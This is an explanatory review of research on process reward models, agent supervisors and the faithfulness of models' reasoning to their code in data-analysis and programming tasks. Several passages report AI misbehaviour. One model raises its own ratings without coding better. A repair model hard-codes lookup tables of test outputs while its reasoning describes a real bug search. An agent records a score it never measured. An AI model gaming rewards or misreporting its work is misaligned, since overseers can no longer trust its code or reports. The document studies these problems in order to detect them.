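A step that is sound and advances the solution scores 1. A step with a fundamental fault that leads to a dead end scores 0. A minor mistake that the agent can correct after seeing the output, such as a wrong file path, scores 0.5. Qiu and colleagues justify the middle value by splitting the reward into two parts:

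$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.5\,I.$$

$G$ is 1 if the step makes progress towards the goal, and $I$ is 1 if it provides useful information about the data. A step that uses a wrong column name makes no progress, but it gets 0.5 because the error message shows that the column doesn't exist. A step that saves a map with a missing zone gets 0, because it makes no progress and the message "saved" doesn't reveal the problem.

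DataPRM scores silent errors more harshly than many loud ones, while the reward used by Yao and colleagues does the reverse. But DataPRM can apply the harsher score only if it detects the silent error.

It learned to score from more than 7,000 annotated examples. Qwen3-235B attempted each data-analysis question four times, and Qiu and colleagues kept the questions on which its final answers disagreed. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored the steps, guided by error categories that human experts had checked. Its scores matched those of human reviewers in 86 of 100 sampled cases. The procedure can be used on new data because it doesn't require a known correct answer, but any silent error that DeepSeek-V3.2 misses becomes a wrong label.

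### Choosing among 16 answers

Qiu and colleagues tested DataPRM mainly on DABStep, a benchmark of 450 multi-step questions about data files. Qwen3-235B wrote 16 answers to each question, and each method selected one:

| Method | Parameters of the checker | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataPRM | 4 billion | 40.89% | 184 |
| Self-rewarding | 235 billion | 39.77% | 179 |
| Majority vote | none | 38.00% | 171 |
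| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | not listed | 36.89% | 166 |
| GenPRM | 32 billion | 34.22% | 154 |
| ThinkPRM | 14 billion | 34.00% | 153 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 72 billion | 29.11% | 131 |

In self-rewarding, the model that wrote the answers also checks them. DataPRM beats self-rewarding by only five questions, but with a far smaller model, and it beats a simple vote by 13 questions. The paper highlights a gain of 11.28 points, but this is apparently measured against a single answer, so voting alone would provide about three quarters of it.

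The mathematical PRM does much worse than voting, and its accuracy falls from 31.33% with 8 answers to 29.11% with 16. A larger pool contains more convincing wrong answers, and a scorer that can't detect them has more chances to choose one. DataPRM's accuracy rises from 37.11% with 4 answers to 39.77% with 8 and 40.89% with 16.

To find out how much of this comes from running code, Qiu and colleagues compared versions of the checker with and without access to the data:

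| Checker | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in text only | 33.78% | 36.67% | 38.89% |
| Works in several rounds, without running code | 34.00% | 37.11% | 38.89% |
| Works in several rounds and runs code | 36.67% | 38.00% | 39.77% |
| The same, with the 0.5 score (DataPRM) | 37.11% | 39.77% | 40.89% |

Running code helps in every column, but the gain over text alone shrinks from 2.9 points (13 questions) with 4 answers to 0.9 points (4 questions) with 16. With 16 answers, the 0.5 score adds 1.1 points, slightly more than running code does. So giving partial credit to steps that an agent can repair mattered about as much as detecting the errors it can't see. Qiu and colleagues report only final accuracy for this comparison, not how many silent errors each version caught.

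On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, the differences are too small to interpret. With 16 answers, DataPRM solved 20 of the 78 tasks that Qiu and colleagues used, self-rewarding solved 19 and voting solved 18.

### Training with the same scores

Qiu and colleagues also trained an agent with DataPRM's scores, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. For an answer with $T$ steps and step scores $r_1, \dots, r_T$, the reward is

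$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{out}} + \frac{0.5}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is the outcome reward. If DataPRM's score for the last step contradicts the outcome, the outcome replaces it.

Suppose an agent writes four answers to one question, each with four steps. Two are correct, and two contain a silent error in step 3, which DataPRM detects in only one of them:

| Answer | Step scores | Reward | Advantage |
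|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | +1.08 |
| Correct after a wrong column name | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 | +0.89 |
| Silent error, detected | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | −1.18 |
| Silent error, missed | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.38 | −0.80 |

An outcome reward would give the correct answers +1 and the wrong ones −1. The method averages the step scores into one number for the whole answer, so they adjust these values a little but don't direct the penalty to step 3. Averaging also lets an agent dilute a bad score by adding trivial correct steps.

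Because the last score always equals the outcome, a correct answer earns more than 0.5 and a wrong one less. This ordering alone doesn't prevent reward hacking. Wrong programs also couldn't outscore correct ones under the ungated reward that Fan and colleagues tested, and their model still learned to raise its ratings without coding better. DataPRM's reward has no execution gate, so step scores also count toward the reward for wrong answers. If all the answers to a question contain silent errors, training favours the answers whose errors DataPRM misses.

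The trained agent reached 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two other data-analysis benchmarks. It did better than an agent trained only on outcomes, but the outcome-only results appear only in a chart, so these percentages don't show the size of the gain. As in Reward-SQL, part of the gain may come from more stable training rather than better error detection. In the training curves, the outcome-only agent's entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 steps and its reward stopped rising, while with step scores entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising.

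### Supervising an agent while it works

DataPRM judges single steps, but some faults are omissions, such as never looking at the final file. AdaPRA, a system from Naik, Chari and colleagues (*ADAPRA*, 2026), therefore checks the whole state of a project against a list of written criteria, called rubrics. It supervises agents in competitions on Kaggle, a website that ranks participants on how well their models predict hidden values.

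In one competition, the agent had to assign short voice recordings to 12 commands. It submitted the label "unknown" for all 158,538 test clips. A wrong file path had made the program load every clip as silence, and the log showed no error. AdaPRA opened the prediction file and found that the predicted probabilities were identical for every clip. It then confirmed that the code was building paths to files that didn't exist and told the agent how to fix the paths.

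This check came from a rubric on whether the agent has verified its submission file. Other rubrics cover whether the agent submits its best model, measures accuracy on data that the model hasn't seen, and has tried more than one kind of model. Of the 19 initial rubrics, 17 come from past attempts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 187 unsupervised attempts on 38 easier competitions, along with each attempt's rank among attempts at the same task. It extracted 906 good and bad behaviours and condensed the most informative into the 17 rubrics. Naik and colleagues wrote the other two by hand.

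Claude Sonnet 4.6 also supervises the agent, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder-Next, while it works. After every 10 of the agent's turns, or 20 in harder competitions, the supervisor reads the log and the agent's files, which it can't change, and runs small check scripts in a separate folder. For each rubric, it estimates the probability that the agent has satisfied it and how important it is at this stage. The agent sees only rubrics with importance of at least 0.5 and probability below 0.6, each with the measured evidence and a suggested fix. An earlier version also listed the rubrics that the agent had satisfied, and the agent reacted much the same whether or not a report contained a failure.

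The supervisor can add rubrics for a particular task. In one competition, the agent adjusted its predictions and measured the improvement on the same data it had used to adjust them. The error seemed to fall from 0.073994 to 0.073592. The supervisor measured again on separate data and got 0.074386, which was worse than before the adjustment. It added a rubric against this mistake, and the agent withdrew the adjusted predictions.

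A new rubric can also be wrong. In a competition to predict the strength of concrete, the supervisor required the predictions to vary at least 80% as much as the true values. A well-calibrated model would have needed an average error of about 9.8 to meet that requirement, and the agent's was about 12.1. The agent tried to comply by giving some samples more weight, which slightly increased its error. Across all the runs, the supervisor added 177 rubrics and retired none.

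### What the supervision adds

Naik and colleagues let the agent make five attempts at each competition. The table shows the average leaderboard percentile of its best attempt, where higher is better. The harness is the software the agent works through.

| Condition | 38 easier competitions | 54 harder competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Older harness, no supervision | 44.5 | 21.3 |
| New harness, no supervision | 60.8 | 25.5 |
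| New harness with DataPRM | 54.6 | 23.1 |
| New harness with AdaPRA, without running code | 63.0 | 31.8 |
| New harness with AdaPRA, initial rubrics only | 67.3 | 31.8 |
| New harness with AdaPRA | 69.0 | 36.1 |

The paper highlights gains of 24.5 and 14.8 points, but these include the effect of the new harness, which keeps the agent's files from one attempt to the next. Supervision alone adds 8.2 and 10.6 points. Nobody knows which attempt is best before the ranking, but if the agent submits its last valid attempt, supervision still adds a similar 10.0 and 8.0 points.

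Running code accounts for 6.0 of the 8.2 points in the easier competitions and 4.3 of the 10.6 in the harder ones. Only the difference in the easier competitions is statistically significant (p = 0.012, compared with p = 0.077 in the harder ones). Averaged over all attempts instead of the best ones, running code adds about 3 points in the easier competitions and about 1 in the harder ones. As in the DataPRM experiments, access to the data helps consistently, but carefully reading files and logs already provides part of the benefit.

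DataPRM's feedback lowered the agent's results in both sets compared with no supervision. DataPRM is a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to score finished attempts, and AdaPRA uses a much stronger commercial model, so the comparison doesn't show that rubrics are better than step scores. In the easier competitions, DataPRM reported a problem in about three quarters of its reviews, and it sometimes penalised an approach only because the agent had tried it in an earlier attempt. AdaPRA's stronger model may also explain part of its gain over no supervision, because AdaPRA gives advice as well as detecting errors. In one case, it worked out how to weight two models, and the agent submitted that combination.

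Naik and colleagues also report fewer process errors (mistakes in intermediate steps) under supervision, but they don't give counts with and without it. The closest figure is from the harder competitions with the initial rubrics, where the supervisor raised 1,277 serious objections and later judged 685 of them (54%) resolved within the same attempt. The agent fixed 83% of the problems with submission files and 55% of those with validation, but only 16% of those about trying too few kinds of model. It might have fixed some of these problems without supervision.

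Many process errors aren't silent errors either. An agent that stops after its first working model ranks poorly even though its code does what it should, so a low percentile can result from a silent error or from stopping too early.

AdaPRA adds its feedback to the agent's conversation without training the underlying model. Naik and colleagues suggest training on the feedback as future work. Even without training, an agent can satisfy the wording of a request and miss its purpose. In a competition to predict who survived the *Titanic*, the supervisor objected that all earlier attempts had submitted the same model, and it asked for different predictions. The agent combined several models, changing 26 of the 418 predictions. It never measured the combination's accuracy and recorded the old model's score instead. The supervisor objected again, but the attempt ended without a fix.

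### Optimisation code that solves the wrong problem

Silent errors are also common in operations research, where a model translates a planning problem into equations and a program called a solver finds the best plan. In an example from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *OR-PRM*, a company may choose at most one of two options. If $x_3$ and $x_4$ are 1 for a chosen option and 0 otherwise, the constraint should be

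$$x_3 + x_4 \le 1,$$

but the solution contains $x_4 \le x_3$, which allows both. If the code runs, the solver finds the best plan for the wrong problem.

OR-PRM, the checker in this work, distinguishes between correct code, code that runs but is wrong, and code that doesn't run. It examines the variables, the goal and constraints, the code, and the output in turn. It explains the first fault it finds and proposes a correction. It reads the program's output but, unlike DataPRM, doesn't run any code of its own.

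Its labels come from a tree search, which labelled about 550,000 steps by whether they led to a correct result, and from GPT-4o, which then judged the steps. Wang and colleagues kept only the labels on which both agreed. This removes many cases where a later repair hides a faulty step, but a wrong constraint that does not change the best plan can still pass if GPT-4o also misses it.

With OR-PRM choosing among eight answers, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B on six benchmarks rose from 48.8% to 61.3%. A comparison on two of the benchmarks suggests that much of this gain comes from avoiding loud errors:

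| Way of choosing among 8 answers | Easy-LP | Complex-LP |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.8% | 3.6% |
| Majority vote, ignoring runs without a number | 88.3% | 9.9% |
| OR-PRM | 89.4% | 12.6% |
| At least one answer correct | 94.7% | 23.4% |

A simple rule that discards runs without a numerical result nearly matches OR-PRM, which leads by 1.1 points on Easy-LP and 2.7 on Complex-LP. Only this lead could reflect better detection of code that runs but is wrong, and Wang and colleagues don't report how accurately OR-PRM recognises such code.

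Another of their experiments is more promising for silent errors. The model received OR-PRM's criticism of the equations before it wrote any code. On Complex-LP, this raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-14B solved at the first attempt from 3.6% to 27.0%, and GPT-4o's from 35.1% to 43.2%. These gains can't come from discarding programs that crashed, because each model had only one attempt. But the criticism can include a corrected constraint, so the gains may come partly from OR-PRM solving the problem itself.

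### The cost of checking

A checker that runs code has to write it, wait for it and read the result. Qiu and colleagues measured the average cost per sample checked:

| Checker | Tokens | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM | 7,061 | 1.00 | 14.9 |
| DataPRM | 21,456 | 2.57 | 24.7 |
| Self-rewarding | 25,283 | 3.32 | 195.0 |

Parallel checking reduces DataPRM's average time to 3.3 seconds, but it doesn't reduce the number of tokens. Checking 16 answers to one question takes at least 340,000 tokens. A majority vote uses no tokens for checking, but it gets 13 fewer of the 450 questions right.

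AdaPRA's supervision raises the cost of an attempt from about $1.00 to $7.50 in the easier competitions and from $1.80 to $8.20 in the harder ones. Leaving out code execution saves only 11% of the supervised cost in the easier competitions and 22% in the harder ones, because most of the money pays for a strong model to read long logs and files.

One supervised attempt costs as much as about seven unsupervised attempts in the easier competitions, or four to five in the harder ones. Naik and colleagues gave both conditions five attempts and acknowledge that more unsupervised attempts might recover part of the difference. They also didn't test a stronger agent at the same cost. Their results therefore show that supervision helps, but not that it is the best use of the budget.

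Checking more often isn't always better. With one attempt at each easier competition, the average percentile was 48.4 without supervision, 49.9 with a review every 20 turns, 56.4 with one every 10 turns and 52.7 with one every 5. Naik and colleagues think very frequent reviews interrupt the agent too much.

### When the request has two meanings

Running code can show what a query does to the data, but not what the person asking wanted. Suppose the shop also records the amount of each payment. The customer with the order worth 100 has paid 80 so far, and the one with the order worth 50 has paid in full. The manager asks for the total value of paid orders:

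| Meaning of "paid" | Orders included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has paid something | 1 and 2 | 150 |
| The customer has paid in full | 2 | 50 |

Either total can come from a query that counts each order once, handles missing values correctly and passes every check on the joined rows. A checker that misreads "paid" the same way the agent did will approve the agent's query, as a generated test would, and one that interprets "paid" differently may reject a query that gives the manager the right number.

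AdaPRA acknowledges a related limit in its instructions to the supervisor: "you verify methodology, not the answer". The benchmarks in these studies don't test how a checker handles ambiguity, because each task has a fixed answer or scoring rule. A company may have a written definition of a paid order, and DataPRM can search documents for one. Without such a definition, a checker can at most run both versions and compare the totals. If the totals agree, the ambiguity makes no difference on this data, but if they differ, as 150 and 50 do, the manager has to choose which version to use.

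## Whether the code follows the stated reasoning

A reward for a rationale can improve code only if the code follows the rationale. Fan and colleagues set this question aside when they tested their scorer, because they kept only programs that did so. Three properties need to be kept apart:

- The rationale is sound if its plan would give the right result.
- The code implements the rationale if it does what the rationale describes.
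- The code depends on the rationale if a different plan would have led to different code.

Faithfulness covers implementation and dependence, but not soundness.

Code can implement a rationale without depending on it, which is easy to overlook. A model might write a sound rationale describing the shop's correct `EXISTS` query, then write that query because it has seen many like it. It would have written the same query without the rationale, so rewarding better rationales would not improve its queries.

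Developers often read the explanation first, and some may read little else. The table shows what a reviewer who reads only the rationale would do:

| | Right code | Wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound rationale** | Approves correct code | Approves wrong code |
| **Flawed rationale** | Rejects correct code | Rejects wrong code, if the flaw is visible |

The worst case is a sound rationale with wrong code, such as when the stated plan is to count each order once but the query joins the payments table before summing. A flawed rationale can alert a reviewer to the error, but only if the reviewer notices the flaw. Many reviewers would miss the unstated assumption in the rationale for the shop's double-counting query.

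Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, compared the correctness of 1,183 answers from four models with the faithfulness of the reasoning behind them. Of the 790 right answers, 185 (23%) came with reasoning that two expert annotators judged unfaithful. Of the 794 answers with reasoning judged faithful, 189 (24%) were wrong. The questions cover logic, facts, mathematics and biology, but not code. Nobody can observe a model's internal process directly, so the annotators looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, such as skipped steps. Their labels therefore partly measure whether the reasoning is sound, not only whether it is faithful.

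### Checks that the reasoning mentions and the code lacks

In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) measured whether models' code implements their stated reasoning. Four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters wrote C++ functions from 166 sections of public requirements documents, giving their reasoning in a few short steps before each function. Each model did this once with a general prompt and once with a prompt that asked for secure, defensive code.

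A script then searched the text for patterns. It marked the reasoning as mentioning a check if any step contained a term such as "validate", "verify", "null" or "bounds". It marked the code as containing a check if it found, for example, a test for an empty value, a size comparison or a statement that raises an error. The analysis excluded functions with no code beyond placeholder comments.

| Prompt | Reasoning | Functions | Code contains a check |
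|---|---|---|---|
| General | Mentions a check | 966 | 33.5% |
| General | Mentions none | 1,016 | 12.9% |
| Secure | Mentions a check | 1,372 | 49.9% |
| Secure | Mentions none | 648 | 16.7% |

Functions whose reasoning mentions a check are about three times as likely to contain one, so the reasoning carries some information. But half of them still lack any recognised check under the secure prompt, and two thirds lack one under the general prompt. In one case, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to validate the HTML content of a website. Its reasoning described parsing the page, scanning it for harmful content and using two named libraries, but the function contained only comments and `return true`. This is a silent error because the code compiles and runs but approves every page.

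With the secure prompt, the share of mentioned checks that appear in the code rises from a third to a half, but the models also mention checks more often. As a result, the share of all functions whose reasoning mentions a check that the script can't find in the code barely changes, at about 32% with the general prompt and 34% with the secure one.

The pattern matching can err in both directions. It may miss a check that the function passes to a helper, and it counts "start with an empty list" as mentioning a check, although the phrase describes none. Both errors make the gap look too wide. But any check in the code counts as a match, even if the reasoning described a different one, which makes the gap look too narrow. Nobody verified this measure by hand, although two annotators reviewed samples for some of the study's other measures. Mahmud and colleagues also ran no functional tests, so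 the figures don't show how many of the functions return wrong results. The models were also weak, with more than a quarter of their functions empty or trivial, so the rates are weak evidence about the models that companies use for most of their code.

*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) tested stronger models, although they are now old too. Six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, each attempted the same 100 tasks from BigCodeBench. Three annotators from a trained pool of 21 rated each piece of reasoning. They found missing requirements or edge cases in 44.5% of the 600 attempts, redundant or unproductive steps in 33.5%, and logical problems in only 7.5%.

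Only 45 attempts had logical problems in their reasoning, so the annotators found no logical fault in the reasoning behind at least 328 of the 373 failed attempts (88%). Coherence is therefore a poor guide to whether the program works. Completeness is only slightly better. Its correlation with failure was −0.22 on the hard tasks and −0.10 on the others, where −1 would mean that less complete reasoning always goes with failure.

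Xue and colleagues have a category for a mismatch between claim and implementation, but their annotators rated the reasoning, not the finished program, so the category doesn't measure that mismatch. In its example, the task is to mark the values that two data series share in a plot, and the reasoning proposes vertical lines where horizontal ones are needed. The plan is unsound, but the code may well have followed it.

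### Altering the rationale

Comparing a rationale with its code can't show dependence. To test that, researchers change the rationale and see whether the answer changes. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, did this for 12 openly available reasoning models on seven kinds of task, including 861 programming problems:

1. The model solves the problem normally.
2. OpenAI's o3 writes a plausible but flawed line of reasoning that leads to a wrong solution.
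3. The model gets the problem again, with the flawed text already placed at the start of its own reasoning, and continues from there.
4. A judge, again o3, compares the two attempts. For programming problems, public tests decide whether the final code counts as correct.

The model counts as faithful if its reasoning and answer are consistent in both attempts, and if the inserted text changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. Suppose the inserted text for the shop's total is the false claim that each order has one payment. A model that then writes the double-counting query is faithful, even though the query is wrong. A model that continues to agree with the claim but writes the correct `EXISTS` query without comment is unfaithful. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction.

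Models were faithful in 24% of the programming cases, the lowest score of the seven tasks, compared with 28% in mathematics and 70% in legal decisions. Individual models ranged from 12% to 38% on code. The proposed explanation is that code and mathematics have strict right answers, so a model that makes a mistake has to fix it at some point to finish the task, and it often doesn't mention the fix.

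Most failures arose after the insertion, and inconsistency was comparatively rare in the normal attempts, so the score doesn't mean that three quarters of programs contradict their rationales in ordinary use. The score also penalises some behaviour that a developer would want. Under the published formulas, a model that openly rejects the flaw and returns to its original solution fails the test, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Still, the low score shows that the text a model has just read as its own reasoning often fails to determine the code, or determines it without a consistent account.

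A test that alters the model's rationale would be easier to interpret if the altered plan were also correct. For the shop's total, someone could replace a plan that uses `EXISTS` with one that lists the distinct paid orders and then adds their values. If the model's code did not follow the new plan, that would suggest the code depends only weakly on the plan, since the new plan has no mistake to correct.

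Simply removing the reasoning can mislead as well. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe faithful reasoning by three requirements. For a prompt $P$, reasoning $C$ and answer $A$, the reasoning is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer. It is complete if the prompt tells us nothing more about the answer once we know the reasoning. It is necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer. One way to estimate necessity is to block the model's access to its reasoning and measure how far the probabilities of its answers shift:

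$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\right).$$

Blocking the reasoning was tested on two models whose answers to science questions had changed because of a hint in the prompt. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. The blocking measure ranked the two models in the wrong order, while a second measure, which compares how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the reasoning and in the prompt, ranked them as expected. Two models are too few to establish that the second measure is reliable, but the wrong ranking shows that blocking the reasoning isn't a safe test by itself.

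### What training does to the link

Han and colleagues also compared versions of the same model with different training. The scores cover all seven tasks:

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Imitation | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |

Reinforcement learning after imitation lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points in both families. This probably doesn't hold for reinforcement learning in general, because MiMo-7B stayed near its original score when trained without imitation. The drop isn't established for code either, because on the programming problems alone, the MiMo version with both kinds of training scored 21.2% and the version with only reinforcement learning scored 20.8%. In mathematics, they scored 7.1% and 33.5%, respectively.

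A crude reward for reasoning wouldn't necessarily keep a model's answer in line with its reasoning. Han and colleagues applied a reward for step-by-step reasoning from Open-R1, a public reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, to the outputs of four models. Consistent outputs received 0.63 on average and inconsistent ones 0.67, so training on this reward would not encourage consistency.

The clearest evidence that outcome rewards can weaken the link between a model's stated reasoning and its answer comes from chess. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained two models to write their analysis in a fixed format. The model lists up to three candidate moves, gives a possible continuation and the player's chance of winning for each, and indicates whether the move captures a piece. It then names the best move. The fixed format lets a script extract every claim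 and check it against the rules or Stockfish, a strong chess program.

After this imitation stage, one version of each model received a reward only for the move. Another also received a reward for correct claims:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{move}} + \lambda \sum_{k} w_k r_k,$$

where $r_k$ scores one type of claim, $\lambda$ sets the overall weight of the reasoning, and the weights $w_k$ shift during training towards the claims the model still gets wrong. In the table, consistency is the share of positions in which the model chooses the move to which its own analysis gives the highest chance of winning. The last column is the average error of those stated chances, on a scale from 0 to 1.

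| Model | Training | Best move found | Consistency | Error in stated chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation | 21.2% | 96.1% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | + reward for the move | 53.4% | 72.1% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | + reward for move and claims | 53.6% | 97.8% | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation | 21.5% | 97.8% | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | + reward for the move | 54.1% | 31.2% | 0.73 |
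| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | + reward for move and claims | 54.5% | 98.5% | 0.29 |

Rewarding only the move greatly improved both models' play but made their explanations much worse. The second model contradicted its own analysis in more than two thirds of positions. Qwen3-8B also began to repeat moves in its list of candidates, so the average number of different candidates fell from 2.20 to 1.65. Rewarding the claims restored the quality of the analysis.

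It hardly changed the moves, though. The share of best moves rose by only 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points. Consistent analysis didn't ensure good moves after the imitation stage either, when the analysis was almost perfectly consistent but the move was wrong in nearly four positions out of five.

A smaller experiment on school mathematics problems gave similar results. When rewarded only for the final answer, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that had first learned the format solved 76.0% of the problems, and its answer matched its reasoning in 62.1%. Adding rewards for correct arithmetic and for consistency raised the match to 88.9% and the share of correct calculations from 65.8% to 90.5%. The model then solved 76.3% of the problems, so correcting many faulty steps produced almost no additional right answers. Because the training rewarded consistency directly, the better match mainly shows that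 the model learned what it was rewarded for.

The chess result may not carry over to code, for several reasons. Stockfish can judge almost any claim about a position, but no comparable program exists for claims about data, such as whether a shop's orders can have several payments. A checker with access to the data can test some of these claims, as DataPRM does with an agent's files, but it has to work out what to test. Coding rationales also rarely follow a fixed format. Checking consistency in chess means comparing a single move with a few stated numbers, whereas a program contains many decisions, and a rationale may mention only some of them. Finally, a model may be able to pick a good move by recognising a familiar position, without using its analysis. Writing a long program that way is probably harder, so outcome rewards may preserve more of the link between the reasoning and the code.

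### Tying the words to the code

One remedy is to make the rationale specific enough for a program to compare with the code. In *Value-grounded schema-graph reasoning for auditable Text-to-SQL in electronic medical records*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model write a query as a series of decisions about tables, columns, values, joins and totals, each with a sentence and a fragment of SQL. The reasoning and the final query are consistent if the steps together contain the same elements as the query. This check would catch a rationale that describes a filter the query lacks. It wouldn't catch the shop's double-counting, because the faulty join would appear in both the steps and the query.

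Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write out its decisions lowered its accuracy. The system compensates by searching the database for values that resemble words in the question and adding them to the prompt. With this help, the model reached 94.3% on MIMICSQL, a set of questions about hospital records, and a 7-billion-parameter version reached 95.6%. The MIMICSQL queries are structurally simple and contain no subqueries. The method relies on imitation and uses no reward for consistency, so the results don't show what such a reward would do.

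CodeThinker does use a reward. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to predict what a given program returns. The model goes through the program block by block and states the value of each variable after every block. Running the program gives the true values. The process reward is

$$R_{\text{proc}} = 2\,\frac{\sum_{t} w_t \prod_{j \le t} \delta_j}{\sum_{t} w_t},$$

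where $\delta_j$ is 1 if the model copied block $j$ correctly and stated the right values after it, and $w_t$ gives complex blocks more weight. Because of the product, one mistake removes the reward for that block and all later ones. The model gets another 2 points for the right final answer, but only if every block was right. This reverses the execution gate, which pays for reasoning only when the result is right.

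The five-line Python function adds an order's value for every payment, so it counts order 1 twice because that order has two instalments. `total` is 0 before the loop and 250 after it. A model that states both values and predicts 250 earns all 4 points. If it states 150 after the loop, it loses the points for the loop and for the final answer, even if it then predicts 250. The reward thus teaches the model to describe accurately what a program does, but it doesn't depend on whether 250 is the total that the manager wanted.

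A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model trained this way averaged 82.6% on three output-prediction benchmarks, compared with 79.2% for the best earlier method. The process reward added about 0.9 points in a version without Qin and colleagues' sampling method. The average share of blocks that the model got right before its first mistake rose from 14.6% to 55.1%, although some of this rise probably came from learning the format by imitation.

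Even after training, many right answers came with faulty traces. If the average share of correct blocks is 55.1%, at most 55.1% of the traces can be entirely correct, yet 82.6% of the answers are right. So at least 33% of the right answers followed a trace with some mistake, though a few of these traces may only have divided the program differently from the reference.

The gain barely extended to writing code:

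| Benchmark | Before training | After CodeThinker |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 82.80% | 83.86% |
| MBPP+ | 71.96% | 71.16% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.54% | 29.94% |
| Average, including HumanEval and HumanEval+ | 72.23% | 72.36% |

Among the programs that pass MBPP's basic tests, the share that fails the stricter ones rose from about 13% to 15%. The drop on MBPP+ is only three of 378 problems, so it may be chance, but the results give no evidence that hidden errors became rarer. That isn't surprising, since the training didn't include writing programs or comparing them with plans. A model that traces programs well could in principle trace its own draft on an order with two instalments and detect the 250, but Qin and colleagues didn't test this.

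Jia and colleagues try to make the code depend more on the stated reasoning. In one of their tasks, a model repairs faulty programs and is rewarded for passing tests it can see. The model can earn this reward by writing a lookup table of the expected outputs for those tests, while its reasoning describes a genuine search for the bug. Penalising suspicious reasoning can change the wording of the reasoning without changing the model's behaviour.

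One approach keeps the same reward but changes how the model learns from it. In one version, the part of the model that produces the answer can't look back at the prompt during training updates, so it has to rely on the reasoning. Another leaves the model's calculation unchanged but stops training from strengthening the direct path from prompt to answer. In the tasks tested, such changes made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning. For code repair, this improves agreement between the reasoning and the code but doesn't by itself mean fewer lookup tables. A program with a lookup table is still wrong when its rationale mentions the table, but a reviewer who reads only the rationale now has a reason to reject it.
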